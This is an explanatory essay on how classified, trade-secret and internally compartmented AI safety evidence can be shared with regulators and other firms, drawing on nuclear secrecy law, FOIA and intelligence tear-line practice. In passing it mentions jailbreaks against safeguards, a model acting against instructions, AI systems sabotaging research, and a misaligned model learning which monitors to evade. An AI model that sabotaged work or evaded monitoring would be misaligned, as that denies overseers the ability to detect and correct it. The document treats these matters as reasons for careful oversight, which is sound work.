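# Sharing AI safety evidence across classification, trade secrecy and internal confidentiality

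## What is kept secret, by whom and under what rules

Safety evidence about an AI model is information about whether the model could do serious harm, or whether the measures meant to prevent that harm work. Much of it is secret. A government may have classified it, or a company may hold it as a trade secret or limit it to one of its own teams. Each of these restrictions is a barrier between an originator and a recipient. The originator is the agency, company or team that produced or owns the evidence. The recipient is someone who needs it to make a decision about safety, such as a regulator or an engineer at another company.

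The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees US nuclear weapons, employs people who know which technical details would help someone build a bomb but may not share them with a private company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see what people ask Claude about nuclear physics but must protect its users' data. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) in a top secret setting, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The two then wanted a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, but neither could share the material the other would have used to build or check it. So NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic tested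 the filter on invented conversations. Anthropic later described bridging the gap between agency and company as the hardest part of the work.

### The evidence concerned

Six kinds of evidence come up again and again:

- Results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
- Weaknesses in safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving such help. A method for getting past them (a "jailbreak") is useful to the defender and the attacker alike. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to the scores its filters produced, and found that this sped up their search for holes.
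- Incidents, such as a user who got real help with an attack, or a model that acted against its instructions.
- Facts about internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models for its own work. Harm can arise even if a company never offers the model to customers, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out.
- Training details that bear on alignment, that is, on whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.
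- Threat intelligence about who is trying to misuse models, and how. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

Developers hold much of this information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how their models did on internal tests, while policymakers often do not. Outsiders who work only from public material cannot easily fill this gap because, as Brundage and colleagues note, such material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Governments know less than developers about the models but more about the dangers, including what an expert needs to know to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

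### Classification

Classification is a formal decision by a government that releasing a piece of information would harm national security. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage expected from release, and the level depends on how severe that damage is: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

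The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates may make the original decision to classify information. Any further delegation of that power must be in writing, by name or position. A much larger group applies existing markings to new documents, because anyone who summarizes or paraphrases classified material must carry its markings over. A report on a commercial chatbot can therefore be classified Secret if the testers drew their questions from Secret sources.

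The classification order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The subjects it allows officials to classify include much of AI safety: weapons of mass destruction, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. The order would normally not cover a company's test of its own model, run at its own expense and from public knowledge. It can cover a government test of the same model, and the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, which could plausibly include a table showing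 which models fail which tests.

A person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. The finding of eligibility is usually called a security clearance. It is a government's decision, after a background check, to trust someone with secrets up to a given level. The check can be intrusive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, as well as advance approval for trips to scientific conferences abroad.

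Need-to-know then limits access to what a particular task requires, so a Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to see everything classified at that level. The order ties this need to "a lawful and authorized governmental function", which does not easily cover an engineer whose job is to repair a commercial product. For the engineer to get access, someone in the executive branch has to decide that the repair assists the government's work.

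A company that wants to hold classified material must also obtain a facility clearance, which in the US goes through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes helping AI companies get and keep these clearances, which requires trained security officers, procedures for processing staff clearances and systems for showing compliance. Cleared contractor employees must also take insider-threat training. The most sensitive work happens in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a highly secure enclosed area that needs its own approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that this kind of security would clash with the culture of AI companies, make it harder to hire and keep researchers, and slow research down. As a result, an AI company's most qualified people may well be unable to read a classified warning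 about their own model.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency may not, for example, classify a test result to avoid the embarrassment of having relied on an unsafe model. People with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, and the order bars retaliation against them. Enforcement is still weak, because people without access cannot use this procedure to contest a record they do not know about.

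In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance when that is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must keep the disclosure small and report it promptly to the originator, and the information stays classified. A plot in progress would meet that standard, but a finding that next year's models will probably make such plots easier is harder to describe as an imminent threat.

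### How private work becomes secret

Most information becomes secret only when an official makes it so, but the US presumes that nuclear weapons information is secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Department of Energy presumes that new information fitting this definition, which lawyers call "born secret", is classified until its Director of Classification has ruled on it.

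The doctrine applies regardless of where the information came from. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. Three years later the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a federal judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

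Language models, too, are good at combining scattered public facts, and Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a chatbot's bomb instructions as a communication of Restricted Data. They suggest that if a company keeps its model on its own servers and can filter the outputs, only the outputs may be born secret. If the company publishes the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and people can extract the information from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. No court has settled this, and Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the *Progressive* decision is not binding.

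Under Department of Energy regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. The department must then announce the determination in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. Basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors (except uranium enrichment) and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made are presumptively unclassified. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps of material production are presumptively classified. If a company's model produces alarming text, that text may meet the definition of Restricted Data, but the company cannot settle the question itself, and asking the government means showing it the text.

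Another rule explains much of the difficulty Anthropic and NNSA had. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data they see in open literature, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. The same problem arises with a chatbot's answers, because a cleared physicist who tells a company that its model got a step right has disclosed that step.

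Private work can also become secret in a second way, through patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of an interested agency believes that publishing a patent application might harm national security, the patent office must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the statute in the U.S. Code, covers even inventions in which the government has no property interest. Some orders only restrict exports and let the inventor disclose the work for legitimate business purposes. The strictest require secure storage and prohibit all disclosure, according to *Invention Secrecy* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

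At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 US invention secrecy orders were in effect, up from 5,784 seven years before. In fiscal 2017 the government imposed 132 new ones, 39 of them on private inventors whose work it had no property interest in, according to patent office data reported by FAS (2017). Two inventors who sued over a secrecy order in 2014 settled with the Air Force for $63,000. Most of the affected inventions seem to have military uses, but the government has not released its current criteria. Aftergood (2018) therefore concluded in *Invention Secrecy Hits Recent High* that the public cannot know the real scope of the orders. They probably have only a modest reach in AI, because a secrecy order attaches to a patent application, and a company that keeps its training methods to itself doesn't file one for them.

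It is unclear whether the government could extend these powers to AI research in general. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites both Acts as precedents for restricting dangerous work, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that classifying research would face a serious obstacle because it would be a prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication), which American courts presume unlawful outside very narrow circumstances. There is little case law, partly because prosecuting a leak can force the government to reveal more secrets at trial. Officials often punish leakers administratively instead, and prosecutions over Restricted Data are even rarer than other leak prosecutions.

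### Trade secrets and what companies give to governments

The owner of information can treat it as a trade secret without an official's approval, and a court examines whether it qualifies only if somebody sues. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), business, scientific or technical information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Facts that an employee takes away in memory can count, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. Lawyers told Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that AI companies increasingly rely on trade secret law against competitors and former staff, because they compete fiercely for engineers and other intellectual property law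 protects AI rather poorly.

Some safety evidence, such as a filter's design or a training recipe, easily qualifies as a trade secret because it would be worth money to a rival. The bare fact that a model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge is less likely to qualify, since a rival gains little from it.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the recipient promises to keep information secret or use it only for an agreed purpose. It can cover almost anything, including information that trade-secret law may not protect. If the information is also a trade secret, a recipient who breaks the promise commits misappropriation under the statute. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders who see a developer's private evidence usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A researcher who instead finds a flaw by probing the public product is freer to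 disclose it, at least under trade-secret law, because the statute does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper.

The legal definition of a trade secret has no equivalent to the ban on classifying information to hide error, so an owner may keep something secret both because it is valuable and because it is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that non-disclosure can conceal bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data.

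A lawsuit in California is testing how far the claim goes. A state law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The judge found xAI's trade-secret argument too abstract and refused to block the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land. It cannot have helped that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, a point that Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case. xAI appealed, and on November 18, 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that refusal. Ten days later the court had published no decision, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

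Companies also share evidence privately with governments. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, so without exemptions a rival could request and obtain a company's test results. Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A company would be wise to get that assurance before it sends anything.

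Other exemptions protect the government's own secrets. Exemption 1 applies to records that are "in fact properly classified", so a stamp alone is not supposed to be enough (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*). Another covers records that separate statutes require agencies to withhold, and litigants have contested its use for Restricted Data. Officials may classify a previously undisclosed record after someone requests it, provided that the agency's leadership takes part and reviews each document individually. The exemptions make it safer for a company to share confidential information with an agency, but they also mean that the agency may learn of a danger without the public finding out.

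### Compartments inside a company

Companies also keep secrets from their own staff by using compartments, which are sets of files, models or discussions that only named employees may access. They have good reasons to do this, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and a company that lets every employee read everything may struggle to show a court that it took "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets.

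*AI Security Priorities* encourages AI companies to design their own clearance-like systems against insider threats, with strict need-to-know rules and a clearance for each person that at least matches the sensitivity of what they read. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* cautions that some of the government's vetting requirements might be unlawful discrimination if a private employer imposed them without a government mandate.

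These rules can separate safety staff from safety evidence. In a small, harmless example, some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who attack its models to find faults, were running routine tests with alarming prompts and did not know that the company's nuclear filter was live. The filter flagged them, and the test was better because they hadn't known. It would have been harmful, though, if they hadn't known about a flaw that another team had found the month before. A company writes its own access rules, and an employee who suspects that a compartment hides a mistake has no interagency panel to appeal to.

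### The leak and the failure to warn

Any arrangement for sharing restricted evidence can leak it to someone who will misuse it or fail to warn someone who would have used it to prevent harm. Tighter rules generally make leaks less likely but missed warnings more likely. American policy addresses both dangers. Executive Order 13526 provides sanctions for disclosing properly classified information and for classifying information wrongly. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. The Congressional Research Service report *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the WikiLeaks disclosures of more than 600,000 Defense Department documents in the same period.

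Leaks get more attention than failures to warn, partly because a leak tends to leave a trace. A document turns up where it should not be, its owner recognizes it, and investigators can ask who had a copy. Quiet theft by a spy is an exception. To find a failure to warn, an investigator has to know that the evidence existed, who lacked it, and what they would have done with it. The people who lacked it cannot complain because they do not know it existed, and an agency may lawfully refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is itself classified. The people who had it may have followed every rule. If harm does follow, it usually has several causes, and the failure to share evidence is easy to overlook among them. An official who shares evidence therefore takes a visible personal risk, while the risk from withholding it is spread among strangers.

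Secrecy sometimes prevents people from doing safety work. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts on how AI might help attackers. The experts warned at the start that progress was difficult without access to highly classified information, according to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026). The group therefore set weapons development aside and studied the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials. Even on that narrower subject, secrecy about real threats and vulnerabilities made it hard for developers to work out how harm might happen, design tests for it, or decide which results should count as dangerous.

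## Deciding what must cross and who needs it

Anthropic could build its nuclear filter from a list of warning signs, without learning how to make a bomb. Many other disputes over restricted evidence shrink once someone asks what a particular person needs in order to decide a particular thing. An originator can work this out in four steps:

1. Name the decision. "Keeping policymakers informed" is too vague. Whether to release a model next month is a decision, and so is whether to require human review of code that AI systems write.
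2. Name the person or body that makes it, and check that they have the authority to do so.
3. Find the least information that would change the decision. For each item, ask what the decision-maker would do differently if it turned out otherwise. If the answer is nothing, leave the item out.
4. Choose the audience. Publication suits facts that many people will act on and that give attackers no help. A regulator can receive commercially sensitive facts that bear on a legal duty, and an outside evaluator can receive evidence that takes expertise to check. Details that would help someone do harm should go to a few named people.

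In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements that could help a government decide, for example, whether companies must keep a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Two of these are how far a company relies on AI in high-stakes research decisions and how often AI-written work turns out to have defects. They argue that a rise in both at once would be worrying. An official could learn of such a rise without seeing any source code. For measurements such as attempts by AI systems to sabotage research, they recommend confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

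One report may have to serve two audiences. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) suggests that companies publish a summary of the risk that their internal models misbehave, but describe their defenses against malicious employees in a confidential annex. A malicious employee could use a public description of those defenses to evade them.

### Internal deployment as a test case

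*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts about internal deployment into four categories and weighs disclosure in each. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does work that shapes the company's own AI research, development or infrastructure, even if customers use the same model. One remedy it proposes is to normalize figures by giving ratios or percentages instead of raw amounts.

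| Category | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: benchmark scores, relation to public models, share of internal computing | Outsiders can judge how dangerous internal models may be and how fast they are improving | Rivals learn about strategy or a new training run, and may speed up their own work in response | Tell auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay; normalize computing figures, or report them privately |
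| Usage: tasks, time spent running without human steering, share of training changes that a human reviews | Outsiders can see where an error or sabotage could spread | Rivals learn about workflows; the public or regulators may object to weak oversight | Publish a broad summary; give details of workflows and autonomy to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations: monitors, stress tests, misalignment scores | Outsiders gain assurance, and experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model learn what to evade; weak practices come to light | Publish redacted or general accounts; send details through secure document systems |
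| Governance: banned uses, who has access, how staff report concerns | Outsiders can judge whether the company has planned for known dangers | Poor processes come to light; companies may avoid examining themselves, or point to a laxer rival as an excuse | Publish a summary; let third parties review the rest in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. If a company will not answer everything, they would start with four questions:

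- Which worrying behaviors does it monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

They conclude that companies can manage most of the risks, partly because some already publish similar facts. The conclusion is fairly sound for commercial secrets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents, gives the agents' total running time as 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor. The ratio does not reveal how many researchers OpenAI has or how much computing they use. But it is also less informative than it looks, because OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times more agent time produces 3.1 times more science, as eWeek's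 *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices from safeguards such as monitors. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves and generally reveal no specific weakness, but someone who knew the details of a safeguard might evade it. Sending those details to a trusted third party also seems a sound remedy. It keeps them from the public, but it puts a copy on another organization's computers.

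Reputation is harder to protect, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as an exception. They write that a summary can spare a company public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator or evaluator from finding its practices alarming. They argue that a company is better off finding such problems early, and that state and EU rules already require some of this information.

The exception is larger than it first appears, although "most" may be right as a count of risks. A fact that would make a regulator step in is nearly always embarrassing to the company, so the risk that nobody knows how to remove affects the evidence that matters most. A trusted evaluator does not solve this. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, let companies withdraw silently from its assessment of their internal AI use and sometimes held back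 an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central. A company with something serious to hide has reason to resist all four remedies, and only a legal duty or outside access is likely to reveal the fact.

### How many recipients

Each added recipient increases the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a report while it still needs to be secret. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for 20 recipients and about 63% for 200.

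The gain depends on what the recipients are meant to do. Suppose the report describes a monitoring system with a serious flaw, and each reader has an independent 20% chance of spotting the flaw (another invented number).

| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone spots the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 67% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 200 | 63% | almost 100% |

Going from 20 readers to 200 raises the chance of finding the flaw by about one percentage point and the chance of a leak by more than 50. On these assumptions, the best number of readers is 17 if a leak would do as much harm as missing the flaw, and seven if it would do ten times as much. In practice even fewer can be enough. METR's *Updates* record that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

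Telling more recipients is easier to justify when each has to act on the information, not just review it. If 200 companies each need to repair their own copy of a faulty program, the last one warned gains as much as the first. A 63% chance of a leak might then be worth accepting, particularly if the repairs take days and a leak would probably take months to happen.

Grimes (2016) provides a check on the 0.5% figure. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, he used a similar model to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. He based his leak rates on three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The rates range from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. At the highest rate, 200 recipients would have roughly a 5% chance of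 a leak in a year.

That is far below 63%, but Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favor the secret-keepers. For PRISM, he counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as knowing the secret, which lowers the rate per person. He also left out exposure by outsiders, such as hackers. The true figure for a safety report could plausibly be above or below 0.5%, so an originator should repeat the calculation with several values.

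A bigger problem with assuming independence is that recipients often share a system. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website (METR, 2026). The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. Hackers had probed the same spot, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private.

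A shared system can make the simple formula's estimate too high or too low. Suppose 200 people can read a report only in one online data room, and the report can leak only through a breach of that room. If the chance of a breach is 0.5%, the chance of a leak is also 0.5%, however many people have access. But if the room has a 5% chance of a breach on top of the readers' own 0.5% each, cutting the list from 200 people to 20 doesn't reduce that 5%, and the total chance of a leak is still about 14%.

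Each secret an evaluator holds may also raise the risk to the others, because an evaluator with several companies' secrets is a more tempting target for hackers than one with a single report. METR was told that the hackers who targeted it in May seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. To limit the damage from a breach, METR keeps its most sensitive data behind internal barriers that exclude researchers who don't need it.

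### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

A reviewer who clears facts one at a time can still release a combination that reveals a secret. The US rule on classifying compilations addresses this danger. Computer security specialists call it the aggregation problem, and *Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) describes two forms. In one, many similar records become sensitive because of their volume. In the other, different kinds of records about the same thing become sensitive when someone joins them.

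Intelligence officers call this the mosaic. In 2025 the CIA sent the White House an unclassified email listing its recent hires by first name and last initial. In *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* (2025), Fredman, a former CIA official, objected that a hostile service could combine even these fragments with public data to identify officers. AI agents make this easier because they can now search many sites and connect what they find. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines this threat for personal information.

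Normalized figures are vulnerable too. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, it reported that the computing allocated to Astra-class models in certain training experiments fell 59.2% in a week. It said allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Together, these percentages reveal the Astra-class share of the computing. Before the drop, the other models must have had about 2.9 times as much (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2), so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. OpenAI may not have minded revealing this, but the same arithmetic can expose information that an organization wants to keep secret.

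Totals can reveal protected information in a similar way. If only two companies contribute to an industry-wide figure, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. In 1982 a US court let the Navy withhold the quantities of drugs it had supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress, even though the records named no patients. According to a Department of Justice summary, the court reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for could work out intimate details of patients' care. An appeals court took a narrower view the next year and found only a possibility that the records would reveal anyone's condition. The appeals court's caution is reasonable, because almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and an originator who may withhold on that ground alone can withhold almost anything.

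Silence and denial can also reveal confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to a model, because a few honest denials let others work out by elimination which models they do have. It also warns against putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. METR gives staff standard answers to sensitive questions and uses an animal codename for each unreleased model, even between colleagues who know which model it is.

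An originator can reduce the problem by keeping a list of everything it has released, to whom and when, and checking each new item against the whole list and public sources. Asking someone who does not know the secret to work it out from the draft also helps. The list has to stay current. In November, for example, OpenAI published a follow-up that added agent usage relative to the cost of human labor, and each new ratio gives a reader another equation for working out the undisclosed figures.

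### Reports that nobody can check or act on

The least information that would change a decision has to include enough evidence for the decision-maker to believe the conclusion. If an originator sends only "our monitoring is adequate", a regulator cannot tell whether the company tested the monitoring against determined attackers or only switched it on. For a monitoring system, enough evidence probably means what the testers tried, how much they knew about the system, how many attempts got past it and what the company did next.

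Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because regulators can later hold a written report against it. This is too hopeful, because regulators can do so only if someone eventually sees the facts that contradict the report. A company can also be sincerely wrong about its own safeguards.

Evidence can also reach someone who understands it but has no power to act on it. Delaney and colleagues note that the California and New York laws on frontier AI require companies to describe how they manage risk and to follow that plan, but set no minimum standard for it. If a company follows a weak plan, an official who reads it may have no grounds to demand a better one. An outside evaluator who finds a broken monitor usually cannot order the company to stop using the model. The originator should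 therefore send the finding to someone who can act on it, or agree before the work starts who at the company must respond and by what date.

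## How intelligence services write secrets so that others can act on them

Intelligence agencies often have to warn people without telling them where the warning came from. If they name an informant, someone may kill the informant, and if they quote an intercepted message, the sender will stop using that channel. So they write two versions of many reports, a full one for readers with the right clearances and another, without the details that would expose a source, for a wider audience. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this in its directives.

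### Tear lines and downgrading

An intelligence report usually combines a claim about the world with an account of how the agency learned it. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 11, 2001 attacks, recommended that agencies separate the two as soon as they create a report. It said they should start with the most shareable version that is still meaningful and let readers request more detail, while the system records who gained access.

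The main tool is the tear line, a mark in a report that separates the full text from a version below it without sources and methods. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* lets writers leave out anything that would identify a source, as well as covert action, counterintelligence information and material that a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms, but they may not change the message. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) says the facts, judgments, confidence levels and words of probability must match those in the classified version, so an analyst who wrote "likely" above the line may not write "possible" below it.

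Reports about threats should generally come with a tear line. If a report lacks one, or the tear line omits something a reader needs, the reader's agency can request a new one and suggest wording, which the originator must approve. The originator normally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. It must justify any refusal, which the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency and ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence.

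Downgrading means lowering the classification of information, for example from Top Secret to Secret. The official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority may downgrade it. The Director of National Intelligence may also downgrade information about intelligence sources, methods and activities, after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. Downgrading to Secret does not help a company whose staff have no clearances, so agencies also prepare unclassified products. According to Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024), agencies were training a team to downgrade information for companies and building a library of cleared products.

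### An invented report and its shareable version

Suppose the CIA has an informant in a criminal group, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reads the messages of the group's two leaders. Together they produce this report:

> SECRET, originator controlled. A technician in the group, who has reported accurately since 2024, told his handler on March 3 that the group has bribed a cooling engineer. The engineer will attach a device to equipment in Company A's data center in Oregon so the group can steal model weights. Messages the group's leaders exchanged on March 5 show that they expect this between March 16 and 18. We judge with moderate confidence that the group will make the attempt.

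A writer could produce the shareable version in five steps:

1. Delete whatever points directly to a source or method: the technician, his record, the handler and the intercepted messages.
2. For each remaining fact, estimate how many people in the group know it. Say that all 40 members know the group wants model weights, 12 know about the bribe, and only the two leaders know the dates.
3. Replace risky details with broader ones that are still true.
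4. Keep the judgment and its confidence level, and add a label for the credibility of the reporting.
5. Get approval from both the CIA and the NSA, since each is the originator of part of the report, and ask a colleague to read the draft as the group would.

The result might be:

> UNCLASSIFIED. A criminal group wants to steal model weights from a US AI company. It has bribed a maintenance contractor to attach a device to equipment in a data center, probably this month. The reporting is potentially credible. We judge with moderate confidence that the group will make the attempt.

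| Original detail | Shareable version | What the defender loses | What the group could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informant and intercepted messages | "Reporting" | A way to judge the strength of the evidence | It has a leak, but not what kind |
| A cooling engineer | A maintenance contractor | The ability to focus on one trade | One of the 12 who knew about the bribe may have talked |
| Company A in Oregon | A US AI company | The location, so every company has to check | The agencies may not know the target |
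| March 16 to 18 | This month | The ability to concentrate guards on three days | Little, whereas the exact dates would expose the leaders' messages |
| Moderate confidence | Moderate confidence | Nothing | The agencies have more than a rumor |

With this, a defender can still escort maintenance workers, inspect what they bring and look for unfamiliar devices, but it can't identify the engineer.

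This version still endangers the technician because it narrows the suspects from 40 people to 12. Leaving out the contractor would protect the technician better, but AI companies would learn nothing new from a warning that criminals want to steal model weights. The agencies could instead send the version above to all AI companies, perhaps through an industry information-sharing center, and give a cleared security officer at Company A a Secret version with the place and dates.

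The credibility label also loses detail about how reliable a source is. For unevaluated threats inside the US, the tear-line directive provides the labels "undetermined" and "potentially credible". A technician with a long record of accurate reports would get the same label as a source whom an agency has only some basis to believe. The directive tells writers to add whatever context they can without revealing the source, and to send an update if their view of the source changes. An originator of AI safety evidence could adopt the update rule with little effort.

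### Originator control and the third-party rule

The group can learn from what it sees a company do as well as from what it reads. If Company A suddenly searched only cooling engineers on March 16, the group's leaders would probably guess that someone had read their messages. A company that began checking every contractor on March 8 would give away much less.

This helps explain a strict rule in ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*. By default, a US agency may pass another agency's classified information to any eligible person in the government who needs it. If the originator marks the information ORCON, for "originator controlled", the recipient needs permission to pass it beyond an approved list and its own organization. The recipient also needs permission to take investigative, operational or legal action based on it.

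ORCON took effect in October 1975 and soon caused trouble. CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* reports that the marking's full impact became apparent only after it was in force. The present guidance is meant to limit these problems. Officials may not apply the marking routinely or where another marking would do, and when they use it they must separate the substance from the sources, for example with a tear line. They should also approve likely further recipients in advance. Requests have deadlines much like those for tear lines. If lives are at risk and the recipient needs an answer within eight hours, the emergency disclosure rules apply.

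Between countries, a similar restriction, called the third-party rule or the control principle, bars an agency from passing a foreign partner's information to anyone else without the partner's consent. One government told the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that states might refuse to share information without this rule. The rule also lets the originator block warnings. If Britain learned of the data-center plot from a third country, it could not warn Company A until that country agreed.

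### Warning people who have no clearance

A one-time read-in lets a person without a standing clearance see particular classified information for a limited purpose. In 2018, US agencies used one-day read-ins to brief state election officials on threats to voting systems. A January 2025 directive, ODNI's *Strengthen, Expand, and Diversify Intelligence Community Engagements*, tells agencies to streamline and expand the practice for companies, universities and other bodies outside the federal government. It also encourages them to open secure government rooms in technology hubs to more outsiders. A read-in can persuade a chief executive that a threat is real, but the executive cannot repeat the secret to the engineers who have to respond, so the engineers need a tear line too.

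A US intelligence agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping has a duty to warn the intended victim or the victim's protectors. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. ODNI's *Duty to Warn* formalized it in 2015, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) notes that the principle is decades old. Agencies should prepare an unclassified tear line where possible, and may deliver the warning anonymously if nothing else would protect the source.

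One senior officer confirms that the information is specific enough for a useful warning, and a different officer decides whether to waive the duty to warn. That officer may waive it if, for example, the victim already knows of the threat or is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or if a warning would "unduly endanger" sources or operations. If no such reason applies, officials should resolve doubts in favor of warning.

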